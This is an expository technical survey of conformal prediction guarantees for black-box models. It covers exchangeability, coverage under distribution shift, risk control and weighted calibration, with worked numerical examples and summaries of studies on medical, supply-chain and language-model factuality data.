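# Statistical guarantees for black-box AI models under distribution shift, broken exchangeability and adaptive deployment: open questions and proposed approaches

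## What the guarantees promise and where exchangeability enters

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches error bounds to a model's predictions. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, such as an interval of numbers or a short list of diagnoses, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. It is appealing in machine learning because it treats the model as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. The model may be a linear regression or a large neural network, well or badly trained, and the bound holds for a finite sample of any size.

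The guarantees assume that the examples used to set the error bound and the case to which it is later applied are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, because every order is equally likely, even though the cards are not independent (dealing one ace makes the next less likely). Data from deployed systems often lack this property, and understanding what then goes wrong requires knowing which step of the proof uses it.

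### The procedure and its proof

Split conformal prediction, the variant in common use, starts from a trained model and $n$ labelled examples that were not used to train it, called the calibration data. The target coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, is $1-\alpha$. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the following procedure.

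1. Fix the model $\hat f$ and a score $s(x,y)$, a number that is high when the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for the input $x$ badly. For numerical answers the usual choice is the absolute error, $|y-\hat f(x)|$.
2. Compute the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$ of the calibration examples.
3. Sort them and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
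4. For a new input $x$, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold: $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$.

With 100 calibration points and $\alpha=0.1$, $0.9\times 101=90.9$, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If the model predicts delivery times and the 91st smallest error is six hours, a prediction of 40 hours becomes the interval from 34 to 46 hours. With fewer than nine calibration points, $k$ exceeds $n$, so there is no $k$-th smallest score and the method returns every possible answer. Coverage still holds in that case. For 99% coverage, the same thing happens with fewer than 99 points.

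The proof uses ranks. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new case's true answer, and suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

(i) The set contains the true answer exactly when $S_{n+1}\le\hat q$, which happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores.

(ii) The rank of $S_{n+1}$ among the $n+1$ scores is equally likely to be any of $1,2,\dots,n+1$.

(iii) The set therefore contains the true answer with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

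Only line (ii) uses exchangeability; the other two follow from counting. In the example, the coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%. Ties between scores can only raise it.

Line (ii) also requires the score to be a fixed function chosen without the calibration data. A model fits its own training examples too well, so if it had trained on the calibration data, their scores would be too low and the new score would rank too high. An analyst also loses the guarantee by picking whichever of two trained models has the smaller error on the calibration data, a less obvious mistake covered in the textbook's exercises.

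The proof does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model has large errors, which lead to a large threshold and wide intervals, but the coverage is the same. The choice of score also affects the width of the intervals and not their coverage. If the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of the local noise makes the intervals narrow where outcomes vary little and wide where they vary a lot.

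*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) treats conformal prediction as a permutation test. For each candidate answer, the procedure adds the new input with that answer to the calibration data and tests whether the enlarged collection looks exchangeable. The prediction set consists of the candidates that the test does not reject. When exchangeability fails, the hypothesis being tested is false. The paper also gives a short proof of a known converse, that any method with guaranteed coverage under every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction.

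### Coverage on average and coverage in the case at hand

The 90.1% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it averages over both test cases and possible calibration samples. But deployers usually calibrate a system once and keep the threshold for months, so the relevant quantity for them is training-conditional coverage, the coverage on new cases given the calibration data they used. This coverage varies from one calibration sample to the next.

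For independent data and continuous scores, the distribution of the coverage given the calibration sample has an exact form. Applying the scores' cumulative distribution function to each of the 100 calibration scores turns them into independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage given the sample is the 91st smallest of those draws, which follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. Its mean is 91/101, the same as the marginal coverage, and its standard deviation is about 0.03. About 45% of calibration samples therefore give coverage below 90%, and about one in 18 gives coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes the mean of the Beta distribution, which is all the marginal guarantee controls, from the lower tail, which determines how often a calibration sample gives low coverage.

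More calibration data narrows the spread in coverage. With 1,000 calibration points, the standard deviation is about 0.0095, and fewer than one calibration set in 100,000 gives coverage below 85%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 points are enough for most purposes, but that many labels are not always available. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) consider aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error bound for each region of the aircraft, and costly data are sparse in some regions. They argue that the marginal guarantee loses its relevance there, and propose a probabilistic statement about the coverage of the single predictor the engineer will use.

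Raising the rank also protects against low coverage, but it makes the sets larger. Setting the threshold at the 96th smallest of the 100 scores instead of the 91st reduces the chance of coverage below 90% from 45% to 2.4%.

Exchangeability alone no longer suffices for this kind of statement. The argument requires the quantiles of the calibration scores to approach the true quantiles, which happens for independent draws from one distribution but may not happen otherwise. Even with independent draws, the statement can fail for full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, which avoids setting data aside by refitting the model for every candidate answer with the new case included. The textbook constructs a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on a fraction close to $\alpha$ of training samples, while still meeting its target on average. Nobody would use this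 contrived score, but it shows that meeting the target on average does not rule out complete failure on some training samples.

Coverage can also be uneven across inputs. Suppose a hospital takes 80% of its images on an old scanner and 20% on a new one, and that the prediction sets cover 95% of cases from the old scanner and 70% from the new. Overall coverage is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.70=0.90$, which meets a 90% guarantee despite the shortfall on the new scanner. A patient scanned on the new machine would want input-conditional coverage, which means a coverage probability of at least $1-\alpha$ for each particular input $x$.

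For continuous inputs, no useful method can guarantee input-conditional coverage without further assumptions. The proof in the textbook takes any input $x$ and any answer $y$, however absurd, and alters the true distribution by moving a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of the probability onto the pair $(x,y)$. Because $x$ had probability zero before, it always comes with $y$ under the altered distribution. A method with input-conditional coverage under every distribution must then include $y$ in its set at $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A sample of $n$ points contains the planted pair with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, so the method must behave almost the same way under the original distribution. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that it must include $y$ there too with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds for every $y$, so for numerical answers the sets have infinite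 expected length. A procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability $1-\alpha$, and the empty set otherwise, does just as well.

The result depends on requiring coverage under every distribution. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the textbook interval for linear regression does have input-conditional coverage, because it assumes a linear relation with normally distributed noise of constant variance. Without such assumptions, a workable compromise is to divide the inputs into groups beforehand and compute a separate threshold for each. Exchangeability then gives at least $1-\alpha$ coverage in every group. The hospital could do this for its two scanners. But each group needs its own calibration data, so finer groups bring back the problem of small samples.

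### From missed answers to other losses

Coverage measures only how often the true answer is included, but a model can also be partly wrong. Software that outlines tumours on a scan, for example, may find most of a tumour but miss its edge, and the natural loss is then the share of tumour pixels it missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from coverage to risk, the expected value of such a loss.

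The setting needs a control parameter $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by marking more pixels as suspect. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on example $i$. It must never increase as $\lambda$ rises, it must have an upper bound $B$, and at the most cautious setting it must be no larger than the target $\alpha$. With $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ as the average loss on the $n$ calibration examples, the method picks as $\hat\lambda$ the least cautious setting that passes a slightly tightened test:

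$$\frac{B+n\,\hat R_n(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The $B$ in the numerator comes from assuming that the new case has the largest possible loss. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case satisfies $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$.

The proof follows the rank argument closely. Imagine a setting $\lambda'$ chosen with all $n+1$ losses in view, as the smallest value that brings their average down to $\alpha$. It cannot be more cautious than $\hat\lambda$, which assumed the worst about the last loss, and since losses fall with caution, the loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no higher than the loss at $\lambda'$. Now $\lambda'$ depends on the $n+1$ losses only as an unordered collection. By exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any member of that collection, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is the average, at most $\alpha$. (For losses that sometimes rise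 with $\lambda$ this argument fails, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on the stability of the algorithm instead.)

If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction. With 100 calibration points and $\alpha=0.1$, the number of misses plus one must be at most 10.1. This allows at most nine misses, and the smallest threshold that meets this limit is the 91st smallest score.

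In a test on images of intestinal polyps, the 2022 paper used 1,000 calibration images to hold the expected share of missed pixels to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed on the remaining 781 images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A single split could easily come out at 11%, which the guarantee permits because it limits only the average.

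The formula also tends to be a little too cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) describes a way to use the allowed risk that the formula leaves unused. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration points and a target risk of 15%, the standard method had an average test risk of 14.21% and the new method had 14.95%. The new method's prediction sets were 17.2% smaller, averaging 8.92 labels instead of 10.77. For a known family of losses, the new method is never more cautious than the original on any calibration sample. Its guarantee is still about expected loss.

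A user who wants assurance about the one threshold they are going to deploy needs a different form of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, aim for

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R(\lambda)$ is the true risk at setting $\lambda$ and the outer probability refers to the draw of the calibration data. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one calibration sample in 20 leads to a setting whose risk exceeds the target. The method lists candidate settings and treats each as a hypothesis to refute, namely that its risk is above $\alpha$. From the calibration losses it computes a p-value for each hypothesis, a bound on the probability of losses this low if the hypothesis were true. A correction for multiple testing then keeps the probability of even one false refutation below $\delta$. The user may deploy any setting that survives,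 and may choose among the survivors by looking at the same data.

In the running example, the stronger form allows fewer misses. For losses of 0 or 1, the p-value can be a binomial probability. Four misses in 100, against a hypothesised miss rate of 10%, give a p-value of 0.024, and five give 0.058. An analyst who tests thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure needs no further correction. At $\delta=0.05$ this procedure allows four misses, compared with nine under control in expectation, and again selects the 96th smallest score as the threshold. The Bonferroni rule, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, would allow only one miss with 100 candidates.

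*Learn then Test* can handle several risks and several parameters together, and it works even if the loss does not fall as $\lambda$ rises, but it requires independent draws from one distribution. Its high-probability guarantee is closer to what an organisation would want to promise if it calibrates once and deploys widely. Control in expectation requires less of the data and gives smaller sets, which is useful when labels are scarce.

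### How exchangeability fails

When calibration and deployment data come from different distributions $P$ and $Q$, one can bound the damage by the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Suppose the new scanner's share of the hospital's images grows from 20% to 40% and nothing else changes. The two distributions disagree most on the event "the image comes from the new scanner", which has probability 0.2 before and 0.4 after, so the distance is 0.2. Coverage for a given threshold is also the probability of an event, so it can fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 90% to 70%. Here it falls only to 85%, since $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.70=0.85$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the general form of this bound and notes that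 the distance is hard to estimate without knowing the two densities.

A growing share of new scanners is an external change. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a team calibrates its intervals in one environment and then deploys the same model in a new market or with a different sensor. The relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. The calibrated threshold balances easy and hard inputs in their old proportions. If hard inputs become more common, the new score tends to rank too high, and line (ii) of the proof fails.

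Dependence over time can break the same line even when the source of the data stays as it was. Take three successive values of a random walk whose steps are independent, continuous and equally likely to go up or down. The last value is the largest of the three with probability 3/8 and the middle one with probability 1/4, where exchangeability would require 1/3 for each. Real series usually mix such dependence with drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ran standard conformal prediction on records of electricity usage in Australia with a target of 90%, and over a substantial stretch of time the coverage fell far below it. (Some methods for such streams aim at long-run coverage instead, the share of rounds in which the set contained the true answer.)

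Finally, the system's own actions can determine which data come next. Suppose a laboratory measures a batch of molecules, uses the results to fit and calibrate a model, and then synthesises the molecule with the best predicted value. The new input is a function of the earlier data, so swapping it with a molecule from the first batch changes the joint distribution, even though the chemistry and instruments are the same. The choice also favours molecules whose values the model overestimates, so the new score will tend to be high. Barber and colleagues mention a reweighting method by Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) for settings in which the statistician controls the distribution of the test inputs. The laboratory can compute the weights from the rule it used to pick the molecule, whereas a company entering a new market must estimate the shift from data.

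## Checking how much coverage is lost on shifted data

A company that uses its delivery-time model in a new market can measure how much coverage it loses there. It keeps the model and threshold from the old market, collects a representative sample of labelled cases from the new one, and counts how often the prediction set contains the true delivery time. The company doesn't need a theory of how the two markets differ. If the new cases are independent and coverage is near 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.5 points with 400. A few dozen labels are enough to detect a very large drop, but telling 87% from 90% takes about a thousand.

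The evaluator should also record how large the sets are and how coverage varies between subgroups, since overall coverage can hide problems in both.

### Coverage, set size and subgroups

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, ran this check on five standard classifiers for chronic kidney disease. The classifiers learned from 279 patients of a hospital in Vellore, India. Eniolade calibrated 90% prediction sets on another 60 patients and tested them on 61 more, where coverage ranged from 80% to 98%. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, it was between 21% and 25%. (The 80% in India came from logistic regression. Eniolade attributes it to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the guarantee does not need good probabilities, and samples this small can produce such a shortfall by chance.)

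Set sizes gave little sign of the lost coverage. Four of the five classifiers still averaged between 0.8 and 1.0 labels per Boston patient, close to their averages in India. With logistic regression, every patient received a single diagnosis, and about three-quarters of those diagnoses were wrong. Only XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, behaved visibly differently, returning an empty set for 53% of patients.

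The coverage of logistic regression in Boston, 23.7%, equals the share of Boston patients who had the disease (23 of 97). A model that labelled every patient ill would have the same coverage. In the Indian data 62.5% of patients were ill, and a change in label frequencies can by itself make coverage miss its target, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated by resampling a test set. The Boston records also come from a small demonstration dataset and lacked seven of the model's 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled with typical values from the Indian patients. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a clinical validation. It is good evidence that coverage can collapse without any visible sign, but a poor guide to how much coverage a model would lose when moved from one hospital to another.

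The same check works for text. Conformal factuality filtering (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits a language model's answer into claims, scores each one for how likely it is to be true, and deletes those below a threshold. If calibration and test questions are exchangeable, all the remaining claims are true with the chosen probability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on models that answer from a supplied reference text. The tasks are writing biographies, solving competition mathematics problems and answering questions people typed into search engines.

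They calibrated the filter once with 50 questions from the same source as the test questions, and once with 50 human-annotated examples that GPT-4 had generated for the earlier work. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. The matched calibration is a useful control because coverage varies even without any shift. With 50 calibration points and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 4 points, so a small shortfall against the target would be weak evidence that the shift reduced coverage.

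Robustness also depended on how the filter scored the claims. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some entailment scorers, which check whether the reference text implies a claim, stayed at or above the target but deleted many true claims. The same scorers behaved differently when Chen and colleagues switched to Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M, so a team that changes its language model has to repeat the check.

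For these filters, the counterpart of set size is how much of the answer remains after filtering, because an answer with every claim deleted counts as fully correct. In a further test, Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, and factuality fell well below the target. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration data restored factuality, but left many more answers empty.

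Coverage can be very low in some subgroups even when overall coverage is above its target. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated an image classifier on clip art of 65 kinds of object and tested it on photographs. Overall coverage was 98.1% against a target of 90%, but coverage in the worst class was 19.2%.

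Pooling data from several sites can also hide failures, because low coverage at one hospital offsets high coverage at another. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to compare a single threshold with separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. On the pooled data, the separate thresholds reduced the coverage error of the worse-covered group for all three predictors tested. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the improvement shrank for all three and turned into a slight loss for one. An evaluator should therefore compute coverage within each site before averaging. Results from small groups need caution, though, because the standard error of coverage with 25 cases is 6 percentage points, and the worst of many such groups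 will look bad by chance alone.

### Why detecting a shift does not measure the loss

Labels are often slow or expensive to obtain, so a significant test for changes in the inputs might be used as a sign of lost coverage. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared input changes with coverage loss using supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models built from decision trees on records from before February 2020 to predict eight attributes of sales orders, such as payment terms. Lee then calibrated 90% prediction sets on half of the records from February to July 2020 and measured coverage on the other half and on later records. Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so sampling noise in the threshold was negligible.

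The table gives average coverage over 50 trained models per task. The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the calibration scores and the later scores, from a single run. (Incoterms are standard trade terms for delivery.)

| Attribute predicted | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 (%) | Coverage afterwards (%) | Loss (points) | Distance between scores |
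|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 0.75 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 0.96 |
| Sales group | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 0.68 |
| Shipping point | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 0.51 |
| Incoterms, per item | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Plant | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 0.74 |
| Incoterms, per order | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 0.63 |
| Sales office | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Lee ran three standard shift detectors, and all of them flagged all eight tasks. One trains a classifier to tell old records from new, and it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. Lee counted another, the population stability index, as positive above 0.002, although the conventional cutoff is 0.1. The rank correlation between the detectors' results and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. For example, the detectors flagged both the sales office task, which lost no coverage, and the payment terms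 task, which lost 77 points.

The reason follows from line (i) of the proof, where coverage depends only on how the true answer's score compares with the threshold $\hat q$. As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out, a shift of any kind can therefore affect the guarantee only through the distribution of scores. If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the cumulative distributions of the true answers' scores before and after the shift, then for a fixed threshold

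$$\text{coverage lost}=F_{\text{old}}(\hat q)-F_{\text{new}}(\hat q).$$

Suppose the delivery company's threshold is six hours and its coverage is 90%. The company then moves its whole business to another country. Every postcode is new, so a detector can identify the change from a single parcel, and the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 1, the largest possible. But if the model's errors have the same distribution in the new country, coverage is still 90%.

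Now suppose the company stays where it is. Five percent of its parcels go through customs, and the model's predictions for them are always off by more than six hours, so they make up half of its misses. Their share then rises to 10%. The inputs have moved by a distance of only 0.05, but the upper tail of the scores has grown, so misses rise from 10% to 14.7% of parcels and coverage falls to 85.3%. With 100 new parcels, a test of the customs share alone, at the 5% significance level, would detect the change about 55% of the time. A test of many inputs at once would usually detect it less often.

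Comparing scores is better than comparing inputs, but a general test on scores can still mislead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, wherever it occurs, whereas the lost coverage depends on the gap at the threshold. Within one run, the distance is therefore an upper limit on the loss. (Two losses in the table exceed it because they are averages over 50 models.) For sales office, the distance was 0.99 but no coverage was lost. Both sets of scores averaged 1.00 to two decimals, so a tiny shift could separate them almost completely without pushing the new ones over the threshold. Computing these scores also requires the true answers, and anyone who has those can count the misses directly.

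Accuracy was no better as a substitute for measuring coverage. On the shipping-conditions task, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6 points. Lee says the models became confidently wrong on the three worst tasks because their predicted probabilities became more concentrated, but this is hard to reconcile with the rise in accuracy on all three.

The choice of score may explain part of the lost coverage. Lee's score adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to and including the true one. A correct answer that the model gives 98% probability therefore scores 0.98 and is left out of the set if the threshold is lower. In the only run for which Lee reports scores, the average on this task rose from 0.54 to 0.98, so some of the lost coverage may come from correct, confident predictions that the sets left out.

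### Predicting the loss before labels arrive

It is an open question which measurable quantity predicts lost coverage before any labels arrive from the new setting. In classification, unlabelled inputs are enough to set limits on coverage. An empty prediction set always misses the true label and a set with every label always contains it, so coverage lies between the share of sets that contain every label and the share that are not empty. In the kidney study, the upper limit would have shown that XGBoost's coverage in Boston was at most 47%, without any diagnoses from Boston. For logistic regression, which gave every patient exactly one label, the limits are 0% and 100%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* develops a bound from the same idea, using the scores of all possible labels for each new input, and states that the bound may be loose.

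No quantity computed from unlabelled data can measure the lost coverage for every shift. The diagnoses for the same Boston inputs could all have matched the one-label sets or all contradicted them, and any label-free measure would have had the same value either way. Han and colleagues similarly prove, for coverage within each class, that labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs do not in general determine the thresholds that the classes need. They construct two possible new settings that look identical without labels, and a method that is safe in both must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

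The proof allows any relation between inputs and answers in the new setting. An assumption that restricts this relation can make prediction possible, and assuming covariate shift also lets the evaluator repair coverage by reweighting the calibration data. But the evaluator has to defend the assumption. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives lower limits on coverage when the new data is unlabelled. However, its illustrative experiment treats the model's loss on the new data as known when setting how much to widen the sets, and in practice finding that loss would require labels.

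A detector can also be designed to flag harmful shifts rather than any change in the data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for foundation models that classify tabular data. It briefly retrains the model's last stage to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set of old cases. When the new batch resembles the old data, these two goals conflict, so the loss on the old cases stays high. An unusually low loss suggests that the new batch differs from the old data in a way that affects the model. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat its competitors on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. However, its theorem covers only extreme shifts, and the required condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers estimated it. The method also targets lost accuracy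 rather than lost coverage, and Lee's shipping-conditions task shows that accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions.

Lee proposes predicting lost coverage without new data, using the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input. A model that relies heavily on one input fails if that input changes. Across 16 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. However, eight of those were the supply-chain tasks from which Lee derived the 40% warning level, and four of the other eight had no real shift, so good coverage was expected there regardless of the share. Only two of the eight tasks outside supply chains lost more than 15 points of coverage, and the share reached the warning level in one of them.

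How well the measure tracks coverage loss also depends on the type of model. On the supply-chain tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.83 for the original tree models, but 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for small neural networks. Two of the neural networks spread importance widely across their inputs, with about 28% on the top input, and still lost 61 and 78 points of coverage.

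## Reweighting calibration data when the shift can be described

An evaluator who finds that coverage has dropped can sometimes restore it without collecting new labels. Suppose the new scanner's share of the hospital's images rises from 20% to 50%, while the relation between images and diagnoses stays the same. At the old threshold, coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%. The calibration data contain cases from both scanners, but in the wrong proportions. Weighted conformal prediction corrects this by giving more weight to cases from the new scanner. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, whose guarantee is as strong as the original one if the weights are right.

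### Weights for a change in the inputs

Let $P_X$ be the distribution of inputs in the calibration data and $Q_X$ their distribution in deployment. The weight of an input is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{dQ_X}{dP_X}(x),$$

which is how many times more common the input is in deployment than in calibration. Under covariate shift the outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in both settings, so $w(x)$ is also the likelihood ratio of the whole example $(x,y)$.

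Only line (ii) of the original proof has to change. Imagine seeing the $n$ calibration examples and the test example as one unordered collection $z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}$, with no indication of which is the test case. If the data are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be it. Under covariate shift, the probability that $z_i$ is the test case is proportional to

$$q(z_i)\prod_{j\neq i}p(z_j)=w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p(z_j),$$

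where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of an example in calibration and in deployment. The last product is the same for every $i$ and cancels. The test case is therefore $z_i$ with probability $w(x_i)$ divided by the sum of all $n+1$ weights, and a quantile that uses these probabilities as weights takes the place of the $k$-th smallest score.

The true answer's score on the test case is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. This does no harm, because moving a score that already lies above a quantile further up leaves the quantile where it is. For a test input $x$ the threshold becomes

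$$\hat q(x)=\inf\left\{t:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\le t\}}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)}\ge 1-\alpha\right\}.$$

The prediction set again contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold, and its coverage in deployment is at least $1-\alpha$ for a calibration sample of any size. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the fraction. But every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have been possible in calibration, because reweighting cannot account for cases that the calibration data could never contain.

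In the hospital, suppose that 80 of the 100 calibration cases come from the old scanner and 20 from the new, and that deployment cases are split evenly between the two. An old-scanner case has weight $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and a new-scanner case $0.5/0.2=2.5$, so each group has a total weight of 50. For a patient on the new scanner, the denominator is 102.5. At most a tenth of that, 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The patient's own unknown score counts for 2.5, which leaves 7.75 for calibration scores. That is enough for three new-scanner scores, or for two new-scanner and four old-scanner scores. Nine scores lie above the unweighted threshold. If five are from the new scanner and four from the old, their total weight is 15, so the threshold has to rise. The score of a patient on the old scanner counts for only 0.625, so that patient may get a slightly lower threshold.

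Unequal weights make the sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which gives $100^2/156.25=64$ here. The hospital has 100 labelled cases, but its threshold is about as noisy as one from 64 cases drawn directly from the deployment mix.

The method can also fail to narrow down the answer when a single test input has too large a weight. Suppose the calibration weights still add up to 100 and an input arrives that is 12 times as common in deployment as in calibration. Its normalized weight is $12/112\approx 0.107$, so the calibration scores together hold less than the 90% of the weight required at $\alpha=0.1$. No finite threshold is high enough, and the set must contain every answer. In this example, that happens for any weight above about 11.1. The guarantee still holds, but the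 output is useless for the inputs that the shift has made much more common.

Using a separate threshold for each scanner would protect against any change in the two scanners' shares of cases. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage at every input implies coverage under any covariate shift. But the new scanner's threshold would be based on only 20 cases. Weighting uses all 100 cases, but it protects only against the one shift that the weights describe.

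Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with about 375 for calibration and a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage with the true weights varied more from split to split than unweighted coverage did on unshifted data. When they cut the unweighted method to $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration points on unshifted data, the spread was nearly the same as with the true weights, which supports the rule of thumb in this example.

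The rule can be too optimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies the coverage of the one threshold that a user actually obtains. How much this coverage varies depends on how large the weights are among the cases that the sets miss. In the hospital example, 64 effective cases suggest a standard deviation in coverage of about 3.8 percentage points. If all the misses come from the new scanner, Pournaderi's variance formula gives about 4.6 points, which corresponds to roughly 42 effective cases.

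Relying on the largest weight, however, can be far too pessimistic. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of deployment, giving it a weight of 21. In older bounds that depend on the maximum weight, the effective size of the calibration set is divided by 21. One earlier method, rejection sampling, keeps each calibration case with probability equal to its weight divided by the maximum, which here would discard 95% of the data. But the subgroup is too small to account for more than a fifth of the misses at a 95% coverage target. The new bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of deployment cases with the largest weights, which is only 5.2.

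A user can turn the bound into a high-probability guarantee by aiming for slightly more than the desired coverage, but this still takes a large calibration sample. For 95% coverage on 95% of calibration samples, with weights up to 4 and nothing else known about their distribution, Pournaderi's bound allows only the set of all answers when there are fewer than 1,100 calibration cases.

### Weights for a change in the labels

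Sometimes the frequencies of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. This is label shift. A disease may be rarer at a second hospital, for example, but produce the same symptoms and laboratory values in those who have it. The weight then depends on the label:

$$w(y)=\frac{Q(Y=y)}{P(Y=y)}.$$

The test case's weight depends on its label, which is unknown, so the method tries each candidate label in turn. For candidate $y$ it gives the test case weight $w(y)$, computes the weighted threshold, and keeps $y$ if its score is at most that threshold. The proof is the same as before, with $w(y)$ in place of $w(x)$.

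If the two hospitals in the kidney study had differed only in their shares of ill patients, each ill calibration patient would have had a weight of 0.38 (Boston's 23.7% share divided by the Indian hospital's 62.5%) and each healthy one a weight of 2.03. With these weights, 60 calibration patients with the Indian mix would have had an effective sample size of about 37. But reweighting by diagnosis could not have corrected for the inputs missing from the Boston records.

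Both kinds of weighting are special cases of a general theorem in the textbook. For any shift, the ratio of the two joint distributions of inputs and answers gives valid weights. Computing that ratio normally requires knowing how answers depend on inputs in the new setting, which the user does not know. Assuming covariate shift or label shift helps because the ratio then depends only on the input or only on the label, respectively.

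### What estimation does to the guarantee

In some applications the weights are known by design. In a randomised trial, researchers may treat mild cases with probability 0.25 and severe cases with probability 0.75. To predict outcomes under treatment for all patients, they can calibrate on the treated ones with weights proportional to 4 and 4/3. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, show that the finite-sample guarantee then applies however poor the prediction model is. (The standard theory also needs a deployment distribution that does not depend on the calibration draw; *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers systems that choose their next inputs from past data.)

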